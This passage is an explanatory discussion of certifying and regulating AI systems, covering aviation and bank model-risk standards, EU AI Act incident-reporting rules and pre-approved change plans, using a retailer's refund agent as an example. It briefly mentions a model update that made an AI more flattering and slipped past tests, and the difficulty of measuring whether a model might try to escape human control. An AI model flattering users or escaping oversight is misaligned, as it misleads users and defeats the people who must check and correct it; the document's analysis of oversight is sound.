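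DO-178C is difficult to apply to machine learning. For the most critical software, it requires testers to show that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a single test could cover almost all of it and prove very little. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has instead worked on evidence about the training data and the learning process, for models that stay fixed after approval. It proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it, and it sets no pass mark for road performance, so two conforming companies may have accepted quite different risks.

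The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance for US banks on 17 April and is expected to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and many AI models, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. If a large bank ran something like the refund process, the guidance would cover its old credit-scoring model but not its new agent. The guidance also isn't enforceable. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. KPMG adds that the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. The British guidance, in effect since May 2024, doesn't exclude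 these kinds of AI, but it applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital.

Most EU duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

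Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone dies, and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

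It is less clear when these two articles start to apply than it is for the other requirements. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and both articles are outside the chapter that contains the postponed requirements. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the monitoring they require is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. A provider should get legal advice on this before December 2027 because, on a cautious reading, the duty to report already applies.

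Refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer probably has neither duty. It could still adopt the rule about preserving evidence, because an engineer who rushes to repair the price field may overwrite the only record of the data the agent received.

### Approving a system that changes every week

Certification depends on the certified version being the one in use. Critics argue that this can't work for software that changes weekly. In the refund process, one week of shadow running and one week at 5 percent of traffic take two weeks, so a weekly version would be replaced before its certificate was issued. Strict approval can also do harm by delaying urgent repairs.

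Supporters can answer that weekly change is a choice. A retailer that can't test a new version in time can keep the old one for another month, and if the supplier won't allow that, the auditor has learned something important about the supplier. This argument is persuasive for a process that can do serious harm, but rather severe for one that mostly sends apologies for late deliveries.

The FDA's predetermined change control plan is a useful compromise. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the provider planned and assessed at the outset. A plan for refunds might allow a new version of the same model or a reworded prompt if it passes the full replay and recorded attacks. A new tool or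 a higher payment limit would fall outside the plan and need a fresh audit.

Planned changes can still cause problems that the plan's tests don't measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more flattering, would have passed such a plan because no test in use at the time measured flattery.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of auditing the most capable models, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A certificate for such a model would mostly record somebody's judgement. Refunds are easier to audit, because a wrong payment is simple to define and can be proved with a bank statement.

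The retailer can also separate the model from the code that rarely changes. The payment limit, the comparison with a stored receipt and the restriction on the mail login are short pieces of ordinary code that might stay the same for years, so an auditor could certify them once and check them again only when somebody edits them. Each version of the model would get a temporary approval under a plan agreed beforehand. The more harm the fixed code can prevent, the less the retailer has to rely on that approval.
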